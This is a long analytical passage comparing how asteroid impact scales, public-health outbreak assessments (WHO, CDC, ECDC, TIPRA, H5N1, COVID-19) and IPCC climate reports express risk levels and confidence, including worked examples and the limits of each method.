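For an energy of 8 megatons, *f* is about 0.0057 a year, or one impact every 176 years. On February 18 the possible impact was 7.84 years away, so the background risk over that time was about 4.5%. NASA's estimate of 3.1% was about 70% of that, and the logarithm of 0.70 is −0.16. By this measure, even when its estimated probability peaked, the impact was slightly less likely than a background impact of the same energy.

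2024 YR4's peak impact probability of 3.1% is the highest NASA has recorded for an object of its size or larger, according to the agency's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Only two asteroids had previously gone above level 1, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper about possible earlier images of the asteroid. One of them, Apophis, briefly reached level 4 in 2004. Its impact probability peaked at 2.7%, lower than 2024 YR4's, but Apophis is more than five times as wide and could devastate a region.

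The Torino level stayed at 3 while the probability rose from 1.2% to 3.1% and fell back to 1.5%. For an asteroid that could cause only local destruction, the next level is 8, which means a collision is certain. The level was therefore less informative than the probability published beside it. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), through which observatories and space agencies coordinate, warns governments of a possible impact when the probability exceeds 1% and the object is larger than about 10 metres. Its first such warning outside an exercise was *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). Less than four weeks later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the probability as 1 in 26,000.

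### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Astronomers work out an asteroid's orbit from measurements of its position in the sky. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. By the time the asteroid nears the Earth, its possible positions have spread into a long, thin band. The impact probability depends on how much of the band the Earth covers and how likely those positions are.

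The estimated chance of an impact can change while the asteroid stays on the same course. Suppose the band of possible positions runs through the centre of the Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, and every position along the band is equally likely. If the band is 1,000,000 km long, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the band to 400,000 km and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3.2% because the Earth covers a larger share of the band. Once the band no longer contains the Earth, the chance is zero.

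ESA (2025) warned in January that an impact probability often rises at first and then quickly drops to zero. Astronomers expected the drop but had no reason to publish a lower number straight away, because the first estimate already allowed for it. They could not know in advance whether the shorter band would still contain the Earth. In the example, there is a 40% chance that it will, which would raise the probability to 3.2%, and 40% of 3.2% is 1.3%, the original estimate.

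Real calculations differ from this example in two ways. Positions near the middle of the band are more likely than those at the ends, so the probability depends on where the Earth lies within it. The Earth's gravity also pulls in some asteroids that would otherwise just miss. According to Borzych, 2024 YR4 would have approached at 13 km per second and hit at 17. Gravity widens the Earth as a target by the ratio of these speeds, which makes it about 30% wider than its actual diameter.

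NASA's estimate of the impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked after two single position measurements taken around a full Moon, when the sky was too bright for most observers. Very large telescopes then took over. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) attribute the estimate's collapse to these telescopes' observations and count 504 observations from 63 stations in total.

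The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 also rose, reaching 4.3% by June 2025. The asteroid's Torino level, which concerns only the Earth, was 0. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. Along the axis used in the paper, the asteroid would hit the Moon if it passed between −260,500 and −257,870 km. The 2025 data put its predicted position at −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. A bell curve with these values has about 4.2% of its area within the impact range.

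In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again. The new prediction was −280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, so the edge of the Moon's range was 28 standard deviations away. De Wit and colleagues ruled out an impact on the Moon in 2032 and any impact on the Earth for the next hundred years.

### What a confidence grade would have added

There is a good argument that these scales do not need a confidence grade. Binzel told Felton (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*, "Nature already has settled the question. We just don't know that answer yet." On this view, the asteroid's 3.1% impact probability already measured what astronomers did not know, and adding "low confidence" would have counted the same uncertainty twice.

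Borzych reports that the Arecibo radar telescope, had it not collapsed in 2020, could have tracked the asteroid within a week of its discovery. Those observations would have had a reasonable chance of keeping the asteroid's rating below level 3. The same asteroid on the same orbit would then have had a lower rating because astronomers knew more about it.

The argument depends on astronomers estimating their own errors correctly, which they can check whenever they observe a known asteroid again. When the Webb telescope observed 2024 YR4 in 2026, the asteroid was half a standard deviation from its predicted position, well within the expected error, though this is only one case.

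However, the probability did not show how much new observations might change it, or how soon. Large telescopes could follow 2024 YR4 until the spring of 2025, but after that it could not be observed from the ground until 2028. The space agencies' planning group could have started designing a mission to the asteroid as soon as the chance of impact passed 1%, but it decided to wait for the remaining observations.

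In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia, an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used a more precise tool than a verbal grade. He simulated future observations and found a 70% chance that the impact probability would rise above 1%, which it did about two weeks later. The 70% figure may still have been too high. A consistent estimate equals the average of the values it could take after new data, so a 70% chance of passing 1% requires a current estimate of at least 0.7%. NASA's estimate was still 0.55% on January 21.

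A confidence grade could also have covered the quality of the measurements. Some observatories had reported positions without error estimates or used outdated star catalogues, and each centre had to decide how much weight to give their data. At the peak, NASA put the impact probability at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. The gap had been proportionally wider in January, when NASA's figure was 0.5% and ESA's was 0.99%. Publishing all three centres' figures shows this disagreement better than a word such as "moderate".

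The impact probability also doesn't reflect uncertainty about severity. Early estimates put the width of asteroid 2024 YR4 between 40 and 90 metres. At the same density and speed, an asteroid 90 metres wide has about eleven times the energy of one 40 metres wide, enough to change the Palermo value by about 0.85. The Torino level was 3 across the whole range, so it didn't reflect this uncertainty. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) has since narrowed the width to about 61 metres, give or take a few metres. For 2024 YR4, a separate confidence grade would have been more useful for severity than for likelihood.

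### What replaces incident history

Astronomers do not need past impacts to calculate *P*, because the same laws of motion apply whether an asteroid hits Earth or misses it. They test the method each time an asteroid appears where they expected it. Few rare hazards have a model that people can test so often without an accident, and it is an open question whether AI has one.

The background rate *f* is harder to check. Astronomers estimate it by surveying asteroids of each size, allowing for those that telescopes have missed, and calculating how often such objects hit the Earth. Craters provide evidence of larger impacts over much longer periods. Meteor Crater in Arizona, for example, is between 20,000 and 50,000 years old, according to Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space*. But erosion removes craters, the oceans hide them, and many smaller asteroids explode in the air without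 leaving one. An asteroid about 20 metres wide did this over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people.

Small impacts happen often enough to be counted. Western Meteor Group's *Impact Hazard & NEO Flux* says that a rock the size of a car hits the atmosphere about once a year and one the size of a house every few decades. Betzler (2025), in *Statistical and probabilistic analysis of meteor and superbolide observations*, used satellite records to estimate the rate of explosions of at least one kiloton. That rate is about 2.9 a year over the whole Earth. The Palermo formula gives 7.5 a year for the same energy, about two and a half times as many.

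The gap may be larger for asteroids like 2024 YR4. ESA says that one of this size hits the Earth every few thousand years, whereas the formula gives one every 176 years. If the true interval were 3,000 years, the Palermo value at NASA's peak would have been about +1.1 instead of −0.16, making the impact twelve times as likely as the background instead of slightly less likely. An error in *f* matters less when astronomers compare asteroids of similar size, because it shifts all their values by about the same amount. But it can put an asteroid on the wrong side of zero, the point meant to show whether that asteroid adds much to the danger the Earth always faces.

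## Outbreak ratings that carry a confidence level

Health agencies often have to rate a new pathogen within days, before anyone knows how many people it has infected or how easily it spreads. They have no model comparable to the laws of motion that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Some agencies therefore grade their confidence as well as the risk, as CDC did for Ebola. CDC adapted its method from those of WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC).

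### How WHO rates an event

WHO set out its method in a 2012 manual, *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events*. According to WHO's *Rapid risk assessment*, its staff now use a standard template and the second edition of an internal guide, both of which build on that manual. In the manual's version, a team goes through six steps:

1. Risk question: the team decides what to assess, for whom and over what period. It might ask how likely a virus is to spread beyond one province within a month, and what would happen if it did.
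2. Evidence: the team studies the hazard (the pathogen), the exposure (who may come into contact with it) and the context (local conditions, such as hospital capacity).
3. Likelihood: the team chooses "very unlikely" (below 5%), "unlikely" (5–29%), "likely" (30–69%), "highly likely" (70–94%) or "almost certain" (95% or more).
4. Consequences: the team chooses one of five grades from "minimal" to "severe". "Minimal" means that few people suffer and routine responses are enough.
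5. Level: a matrix combines the two into a low, moderate, high or very high risk.
6. Confidence: the team grades how good its information is.

WHO rates the risk separately for the country, the region and the world. These ratings help its Director-General decide whether to convene an Emergency Committee, which advises on declaring an international emergency.

WHO also publishes two tools for governments. The *User manual for the Member State Rapid Risk Assessment (MS-RRA) tool* covers a detailed assessment in which teams record information gaps and assign confidence levels. The *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* describes a shorter procedure for urgent cases, which links each risk level to predefined actions.

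A confidence grade does not show whether a rating is more likely to be too high or too low. Suppose a team thinks the chance of spread is between 10% and 60%, and rates it "unlikely" with low confidence. Readers cannot tell whether the other rating the team considered was "likely" or "very unlikely", although "likely" would call for much more preparation.

### The European and US methods

ECDC published its guidance in 2011 and added the *Operational tool on rapid risk assessment methodology* in 2019. European assessors define the question, collect and check information about the event, search the literature, appraise the evidence and estimate the risk. To estimate the risk, they use one decision tree to determine probability and another to determine impact, then combine the two in a matrix. Fixed questions make it easier for a second team to repeat the assessment and find where it disagrees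 with the first.

| | WHO | ECDC | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Chance that the event in the risk question happens | Likelihood of transmission in the population | Probability or extent of infection across a population |
| Severity | Consequences for health and society | Severity of the disease | Severity of the disease, available treatment and disruption |
| Merging rule | Matrix | Decision trees, then a matrix | Matrix |
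| Ratings for | A country, its region and the world | Populations in Europe | The general US population and selected groups |

The differences in the first row can make compatible ratings look contradictory. If a few more farm workers are sure to catch bird flu from animals, WHO can call further human cases "almost certain". CDC can still call the likelihood of infection in the general population "very low", because very few people in that population will catch the virus.

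CDC rates the risk to the general population in every assessment and adds ratings for groups that are more exposed, less immune or likely to be more severely affected. Its assessors may let one factor decide the likelihood rating if they consider it more important than the others. This flexibility is sensible for an unusual pathogen, but it makes the rating harder to reproduce.

British agencies base confidence on the quality of the evidence. *Appendix B. Assessing the quality of evidence and confidence in the risk* classifies expert consensus as good evidence, along with systematic reviews and randomized trials. Early in an outbreak, experts may agree simply because they all lack the same data, so this rule could make confidence ratings too high.

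### Scoring flu viruses before a pandemic

Experts use WHO's Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA) to assess animal flu viruses that might start to spread among people. They judge how likely a virus is to achieve sustained human-to-human transmission and how much harm it would then cause. WHO launched the tool in 2016 and revised it in 2020.

*Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its first 11 results. WHO's flu programme compiles the data on ten risk elements, such as disease severity and transmission in laboratory animals. Each expert scores the elements in their own field from 1 to 10, where below 4 is low risk and 8 or more is high risk. They also give the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague, and a confidence score from 1 (expert judgement only) to 5 (reliable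 datasets). The experts then discuss their reasons in a teleconference and may revise their scores.

WHO multiplies the average score for each element by a weight and adds up the results. Seven elements determine the likelihood score:

| Element | Weight | H7N9, 2016 | H5 clade 2.3.4.4b, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infection | 0.370 | 6.13 | 3.85 |
| Lack of population immunity | 0.228 | 9.11 | 8.45 |
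| Transmission in animal models | 0.156 | 7.91 | 1.75 |
| Receptor binding | 0.109 | 6.18 | 2.00 |
| Genomic characteristics | 0.073 | 5.91 | 3.80 |
| Infection in animals | 0.044 | 5.43 | 5.56 |
| Geographical distribution in animals | 0.020 | 5.40 | 8.07 |
| Weighted total | | 7.03 | 4.53 |

H7N9, a bird flu that had infected 798 people in China by September 2016, has the highest likelihood score so far. Clade 2.3.4.4b is the branch of H5 viruses that later reached American dairy cows.

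The weights come from a ranking of the elements by importance, not from data on past pandemics. With *n* elements, the one ranked *k*th gets a weight of (1/*k* + 1/(*k*+1) + … + 1/*n*)/*n*. The top-ranked of seven elements therefore gets (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7)/7, or 0.370.

A total of 7.03 does not mean a 70% chance of a pandemic. The total is a sum, so a high score on one element can make up for a low score on another. This is a drawback because a virus must be able to spread between people to cause a pandemic. If a virus dropped from 10 to 1 on both animal transmission and receptor binding (how well it attaches to human cells), its total would fall by only 2.4 points.

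TIPRA gives more information about uncertainty than a single grade would. WHO plots likelihood against impact, with error bars that show how much the experts' scores varied, and reports the average confidence for each element separately. The confidence scores do not affect the totals. Confidence was high for H7N9 and low for H9N2, a milder bird flu with less data.

When confidence is kept out of the total, experts must still decide how to score an element without data. In 2016, they had no laboratory measurements of how H5N6 viruses bind to human receptors, and gave that element an average score of 2.80, a low risk. By 2018, measurements had shown that some of these viruses could bind to human-type receptors, and the average rose to 5.00. But when experts had no ferret data for a swine virus, they scored its transmission in animals 5.82, a moderate risk. A low score can therefore reflect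 missing evidence in one assessment but not in another.

The error bars can also hide differences among viruses. In 2016, experts scored all H9N2 viruses together and gave them a likelihood of 6.11. In 2019, they scored two lineages separately and gave one 6.04 and the other 4.85.

### H5N1 from 2024 to 2026

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people with reported infections since 1997. In March 2024, US officials reported the first known outbreak in dairy cows, and a week later Texas reported that a dairy worker had caught the virus.

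The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) jointly assess the virus. The table shows the levels in FAO/WHO/WOAH (2024, 2025, 2026) and in CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2025). The last row comes from Europa Press's *EEUU notifica la primera muerte en el mundo por gripe aviar*.

| Date | Agency | General public | People exposed to animals | Evidence at the time |
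|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | FAO/WHO/WOAH | Low | Low to moderate | A limited number of human infections |
| February 2025 | CDC | Low | Moderate to high | 70 US cases since 2024, three of them without known animal exposure |
| July 2025 | FAO/WHO/WOAH | Low | Low to moderate | A growing but still limited number of human infections |
| May 2026 | FAO/WHO/WOAH | Low | Low to moderate | 12 more human cases worldwide; 1,088 infected US dairy herds since 2024 |
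| November 2026 | WHO | Low | Low to moderate | Three infected dairy workers in Washington State; first death linked to dairy cattle |

CDC had moderate confidence in its ratings for both groups because animal testing varied from place to place, nobody knew how many wild birds carried the virus, and the effect of the route of infection on severity was unclear. The key points of the 2026 joint assessment give no confidence level but include a warning that the assessment may change rapidly.

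WHO's levels for H5N1 have stayed the same for more than two years, and the 2026 assessment gives good reasons for this. Investigators had found no human-to-human transmission, the viruses remained adapted to birds, and in most experiments they did not spread efficiently between animals through respiratory droplets. In the United States, reported human cases became much rarer, with about five in the 21 months after CDC's assessment, though less testing could explain part of that fall.

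TIPRA scores showed a change that the public level did not. In October 2024, experts scored the virus from dairy cows 5.62 for likelihood and 4.25 for impact, with moderate confidence in both. The broader group of H5 viruses had scored 4.53 and 4.18 in 2021. WHO modelled TIPRA on CDC's tool for assessing pandemic potential. According to FERN's *Risk assessment validates ongoing U.S. response to H5N1 virus, says CDC*, the virus from the Texas worker scored "moderate" on CDC's tool for future emergence and impact, while CDC still considered the current risk to the public low.

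For people exposed to animals, CDC's level is higher than WHO's, partly because the agencies rate different things. The joint assessments rate the risk of infection worldwide. CDC combines the likelihood of infection in the United States with its impact, including the financial losses from culling animals. CDC's exposed group is also very broad, from workers in milking parlours to visitors at petting zoos, and CDC rates their likelihood of infection as "low to high" mainly because their exposure differs so much. Dividing the group would narrow that range much more than further evidence would.

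Undetected infections affect both the likelihood and impact ratings. In one survey, 7% of tested dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado had antibodies to the virus. CDC expects the true death rate to be below 50% because many mild cases go unreported. Suppose doctors report 100 infections and 50 deaths, and a survey then finds 1,000 infections. The likelihood of infection is ten times higher than it seemed, and the death rate falls from 50% to 5%, but the number of deaths is still 50. CDC's grid handles this reasonably well, since raising likelihood by one step and lowering impact by one step leaves the risk level unchanged. The risk level can therefore be less uncertain than the likelihood and impact ratings used to set it.

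### COVID-19 in January 2020

On January 23, 2020, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, described the risk from the new coronavirus as very high in China and high regionally and globally, but WHO's situation reports for January 23, 24 and 25 gave the global risk as "moderate". The January 26 report gave it as "high", with a footnote explaining that the three earlier reports had misstated the global level. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30 and raised the global level to "very high" on February 28.

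Readers who saw "moderate" on Saturday and "high" on Sunday could easily have missed the footnote and concluded that new evidence had arrived overnight. A short note beside each level on what had changed since the last one would have made the mistake easier to spot, though a confidence grade would not have prevented it. WHO now numbers the versions of its assessments, and by June 9, 2026, it had reached version 3 for that year's Ebola outbreak.

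The January 2020 ratings had no confidence grade either. Scientists did not yet know how many mild cases doctors were missing or how often people without symptoms passed on the virus. A rating of "high, low confidence" would have shown that the evidence was weak, but not whether the true risk was more likely to be higher or lower. WHO could instead have given a range of levels and named the finding that would decide between them. For example, it could have rated the global risk "high" and said it would raise the rating to "very high" if people without symptoms proved to be spreading the virus widely.

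### Do assessors agree, and are they right?

There is little evidence on either question. TIPRA's records show that experts can differ widely even with the same data. For one group of swine flu viruses, experts scored population immunity anywhere from 3 to 9 because they disagreed about how well existing antibodies would protect people. Yamaji and colleagues treat such differences as useful information and do not force a consensus.

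TIPRA and CDC's tool reportedly gave similar results for six of the seven viruses that both had assessed. This agreement shows that the results do not depend much on which tool the experts use. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the tools share a design and rely on the same published research.

WHO has tested TIPRA against one real pandemic. In 2017, experts scored a swine virus that later supplied six of the eight gene segments of the 2009 pandemic virus, using only information from before that pandemic. Its likelihood score was between 5.46 and 6.03, and its impact score was 4.36. Yamaji and colleagues call the exercise a proof of principle, but the result is modest. Five of the other ten results had likelihood scores above the top of that range, and the highest were for H7N9, which has not caused a pandemic. Only one of the ten had a lower impact score. The experts also knew that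 the swine virus had contributed to a pandemic. However, they scored a precursor rather than the pandemic virus, and WHO warns that TIPRA cannot predict which virus will cause the next pandemic.

The percentages in WHO's manual would allow a broader test. If teams rated 40 events "unlikely", between 2 and about 12 of them should happen. CDC doesn't attach percentages to its likelihood words, so nobody could score them this way. Even WHO's ratings would be hard to score, because a high rating may lead to a response that prevents the event. CDC publishes reviews of how its seasonal forecasts for respiratory disease turned out, but lists no similar reviews of its outbreak ratings.

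### When "low" sounds like reassurance

Critics of these ratings can object that the public hears "low risk" and ignores the confidence grade. In July 2024, for example, Tedros said that the risk to the public from H5N1 was low but that limited surveillance of animals made accurate assessments difficult, according to allAfrica. A headline that reported only the low risk would make the virus sound better understood than it was.

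The objection is even stronger because "low" describes the present risk. To use invented figures, if H5N1 had a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic that killed a million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 deaths a year. The 2026 joint assessment counted only 12 new human infections since the previous assessment. CDC discusses the possibility of a pandemic in a separate section on future risk but doesn't assign it a risk level, so its rating of "low, moderate confidence" leaves out what could be most of the expected loss.

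If agencies rounded the level up to "moderate" until surveillance improved, the level might not change when the virus began to spread between people, and officials would lose a way to signal that spread. Publishing a pandemic score beside the current level, as with TIPRA, avoids this problem if journalists report both.

CDC also lists findings that would change its assessment, such as spread between people outside a household, sustained spread among pigs, or more cases without any link to animals. The UK Health Security Agency's *Influenza A H5N1 human health risk assessment* (2024) describes similar indicators, which the agency uses to judge whether the virus has more opportunity to evolve or has already begun to. Such lists are more informative than "low confidence" because they name what to watch for. But some of CDC's items, such as "large or sudden increases" in cases, have no numerical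 threshold, so officials have to decide after the fact whether an increase was large enough.

The Center for Outbreak Response Innovation (CORI) at Johns Hopkins describes the current situation instead of relying on one word. CORI's *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026) placed the United States in "Scenario 2" on May 28, with the virus spreading mostly among animals, no new human infections and no reported spread between people. Anyone could check that description against the news. When dairy workers in Washington State fell ill that autumn, "no new human infections" was no longer true, but there was still no reported spread between people. WHO's risk level remained "low" throughout.

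## Climate risk levels and the confidence in them

Health agencies have to grade their confidence within days, but climate scientists have years and follow written rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, publishes a large assessment of climate research every six or seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts, and Working Group III ways to limit warming. All three use the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

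### The evidence-and-agreement grid

A team of authors starts by judging the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The team also judges agreement as low, medium or high. These two judgements place the finding in a grid, which affects what the authors may report:

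| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |
| Low agreement | Only the grid terms | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood if possible |

If authors cannot give a confidence level or a likelihood where the table says "if possible", they report the grid terms instead, such as "medium evidence, high agreement".

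Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. It rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula connects them, so two teams could give different confidence levels to findings with the same evidence and agreement ratings. Authors therefore have to write a "traceable account" in the chapter, explaining how they judged both.

The grid helps with a problem in the British outbreak method, which counts expert consensus as good evidence. When climate experts agree mainly because they all lack data, authors can write "limited evidence, high agreement". Readers could not see both facts from a single confidence level.

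Authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and explain why they included them. This keeps a long report readable, but a reader who counts the confidence levels in it will overestimate how much scientists know.

### When authors use likelihood, confidence or both

Likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
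| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

These ranges overlap, unlike the bands in WHO's outbreak manual. An outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", so "likely" sets only a minimum probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely an outcome is. This avoids the weakness of the "fair chance" band that Thumlert and colleagues proposed for avalanches.

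The terms authors use depend on how much they know about a quantity. If they barely understand the processes behind it, they report only evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they give a confidence level where they can. If they can give a range, they add a likelihood if possible and otherwise only a confidence level. If they can estimate a probability or a full distribution, they report it, and their confidence in it should be high or very high.

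Authors usually use either confidence terms or likelihood terms. They may omit the confidence level from a likelihood statement when confidence is high or very high, so "likely" on its own implies at least high confidence. This exemption does not cover medium confidence, which suggests that authors should give both terms when a probability is less well founded.

Readers still have trouble comparing findings. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC describes an increase in hot extremes over most land regions as "virtually certain", which means a probability of at least 99%. It gives "high confidence" to an increase in heavy precipitation, and reports with "medium evidence, high agreement" that sudden losses of food production have become more frequent. "High confidence" has no number attached, so a reader cannot tell whether the increase in heavy precipitation is less certain than the increase in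 hot extremes, or by how much.

The sixth assessment kept the 2010 scales, and the IPCC does not appear to have replaced them for the seventh. In May, the IPCC (2026) published background material for a workshop, covering artificial intelligence, systematic reviews and the evaluation of past policies. Experts reviewed the first draft of Working Group I's new report between August 10 and October 2, 2026, so any revision to the guidance would now come after its authors had written a full draft.

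### The burning embers

The IPCC also publishes risk levels. In 2001, it grouped the dangers of climate change into five "reasons for concern": unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of impacts, total global impacts, and large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It drew each as a bar whose colour changes at higher global temperatures, and the diagrams became known as burning embers.

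The bars have had four levels since the fifth assessment:

| Level | Colour | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | White | Scientists cannot detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
| Moderate | Yellow | Scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence |
| High | Red | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Very high | Purple | The risk of severe impacts is very high, the impacts are largely irreversible or the climate hazard persists, and people or ecosystems have limited ability to adapt |

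*Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria that IPCC authors weigh to set these levels: the size of the consequences, how likely they are, when they would happen, how long they would last, and how well people could respond. Likelihood and severity both count towards the level, but the authors decide how to combine them instead of using a matrix.

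Each transition between two risk levels has its own temperature range and confidence level. For example, the fifth assessment assigned high confidence to the temperature range at which the risk from extreme weather becomes moderate, but only medium confidence to the transitions for large-scale events, because projections of when ice sheets would be lost were very uncertain.

Confidence also affects the risk level, because a risk becomes "moderate" only when scientists can attribute impacts to climate change with at least medium confidence. A region with damage but few measurements could stay white, and new instruments could turn it yellow even if the damage stayed the same. The fourth assessment's criteria for these risks included both the likelihood of the estimates and the confidence in them. The fifth assessment introduced the attribution requirement. *Burning Embers* (Zommers, Marbaix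 and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this requirement helps explain why the fifth assessment rated the risk from extreme weather slightly lower than the fourth did at the same temperature.

### An ember from the sixth assessment

The ember for unique and threatened systems covers coral reefs, Arctic ecosystems that depend on sea ice, mountain glaciers and similar systems. In this table, temperatures are global warming above pre-industrial levels, and the figures for 2014 are from the fifth assessment:

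| Transition | 2014 | 2022: start | 2022: median | 2022: end | Confidence in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | Below 0.6°C | 0.4°C | 0.5°C | 0.7°C | Very high |
| Moderate to high | About 1.6°C | 0.7°C | 0.9°C | 1.2°C | Very high |
| High to very high | About 2.6°C | 1.2°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C | High |

The evidence for the first transition is entirely historical. Scientists first detected climate impacts on coral reefs in the 1980s, when warming was about 0.4°C. The upper limit of 0.7°C comes from the 1990s, when species in several ecosystems were already shifting their ranges.

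The second transition is also based mainly on observed damage. In 2015 and 2016, half of the shallow-water coral died across the northern and central two thirds of the Great Barrier Reef, and in 2018 the number of new corals settling there was 11% of the long-term average. Average Arctic sea ice area between August and October was 25% smaller in the 2010s than in 1979–1988. Both changes happened at about 0.9°C of warming, the median for this transition.

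Authors had to rely more on projections for the last transition, and their confidence in it was one step lower than in the other two. At 1.5°C, coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90%. At 2°C, 18% of the 34,000 insect species in one study would lose more than half of the area with a suitable climate, compared with 6% at 1.5°C.

The IPCC prints temperature projections beside the ember, which does not itself show how likely each temperature is. In the lowest-emission scenario, warming in 2081–2100 is "very likely" to be between 1.0°C and 1.8°C. That range starts late in the transition to high risk and ends well into the transition to very high risk. In the highest-emission scenario, warming is "very likely" to be between 3.3°C and 5.7°C, far above the end of the last transition. This separation follows the 2010 guidance, under which authors assess a cause and its effect separately. However,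 a reader cannot multiply the two assessments to get the probability of very high risk, because "high confidence" has no numerical value, unlike "very likely", and the scenarios have no probabilities either.

The embers also show the risk if there is little or no further adaptation, rather than a forecast of what will happen. They leave out harm caused by attempts to limit climate change, such as using farmland for energy crops.

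### How stable the levels have been

Between 2014 and 2022, the warming level at which risk passes from moderate to high fell by about 0.7°C, and the level at which it passes from high to very high fell by about 1.1°C. Revised estimates of past warming account for less than 0.1°C of these changes, according to Marbaix and colleagues, and the IPCC attributes the changes to new evidence and knowledge. That explanation is plausible for coral reefs, because mass bleaching between 2014 and 2017 provided direct evidence of a danger that had previously been projected.

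The change is also a rough test of the confidence levels. The 2014 estimate for the transition to very high risk was about 2.6°C, with high confidence, but the whole 2022 range is below that. If "high confidence" had meant high resilience, the estimate should have changed much less. The estimate for the first transition barely changed. These are only two transitions on one ember, and neither test compares the estimates with the true threshold.

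Most revisions to the embers since 2001 have also raised the assessed risk at a given temperature. Zommers and colleagues report that the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C in the third assessment to 1.5°C in an update based on the fourth. The temperature at which the risk of large-scale events becomes high fell from about 5.5°C in 2001 to below 2°C in a 2018 special report. Exceptions include the slightly lower rating for extreme weather in the fifth assessment.

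As with the asteroid's impact probability, nobody should be able to predict which way a well-judged estimate will move. A long run of downward revisions therefore suggests that the earlier estimates were too high, although the five embers share much of their evidence and so are not independent tests. Authors may also have stayed too close to the previous report's figures each time, a tendency that Mastrandrea and colleagues warned about in 2010. Zommers and colleagues attribute most of the change to better science and a broader literature, but say that a full explanation would need more analysis. The definitions of the levels also changed.

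### How authors place the transitions

The first embers, published in the 2001 report, were agreed on in meetings, and the process was not documented systematically. During work on the fourth assessment, some people objected that both the choice of concerns and the risk levels depended too much on expert judgement. Working Group II published its results only as text, and an updated diagram of the five concerns appeared later in a journal article.

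For a 2019 special report on land, eight authors used a formal expert elicitation. They recorded evidence from more than 300 articles in a shared database and agreed on thresholds for the levels. They counted a risk as moderate, for instance, if it was likely to harm fewer than 1 million people or affect between 50 and 300 million hectares. The elicitation had three rounds:

1. Each expert privately gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate for each transition, with reasons.
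2. The experts saw everyone's answers without names and could revise their own.
3. A facilitator led a discussion of each transition until the group reached a consensus.

On the ember for the stability of food supplies, the experts' estimates for two of the three transitions moved closer together between the first and second rounds, while those for the transition from moderate to high risk hardly changed. Anonymous answers make it harder for a senior scientist to dominate the group. But the published ember shows only the consensus, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed from the start or compromised at the end. Critics have asked the IPCC to show the full range of the experts' judgements.

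Another 2019 report, on oceans and ice, used scores instead. It scored four kinds of coastal places, including large cities and atoll islands, on flooding, erosion, the density of buildings and other factors. Factors that increase risk had positive scores and protective measures had negative ones. The report then added the scores and converted totals between 0 and 75 into nine levels, from undetectable to extremely high. The steps are easy to follow, but they assume that a point for erosion represents as much risk as a point for flooding. Zommers and colleagues say that the link between the scores and the risk still needs validation.

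The sixth assessment used an elicitation much like the one for the land report. Experts reviewed the literature and placed the transitions independently, then saw anonymous group results, revised their answers and met online to agree on final values. Other chapter authors reviewed the results but did not change any temperatures.

The procedure is now easier to trace than the reasons for individual judgements. Marbaix and colleagues compiled a database of 147 embers for specific risks, such as heat deaths or crop losses. They found that some chapters explain each transition while others discuss the risks without linking them to the embers. In some cases the reasons may survive only in unpublished records of the elicitation. The researchers excluded one ember from their analysis because the information about one of its transitions seemed inconsistent.

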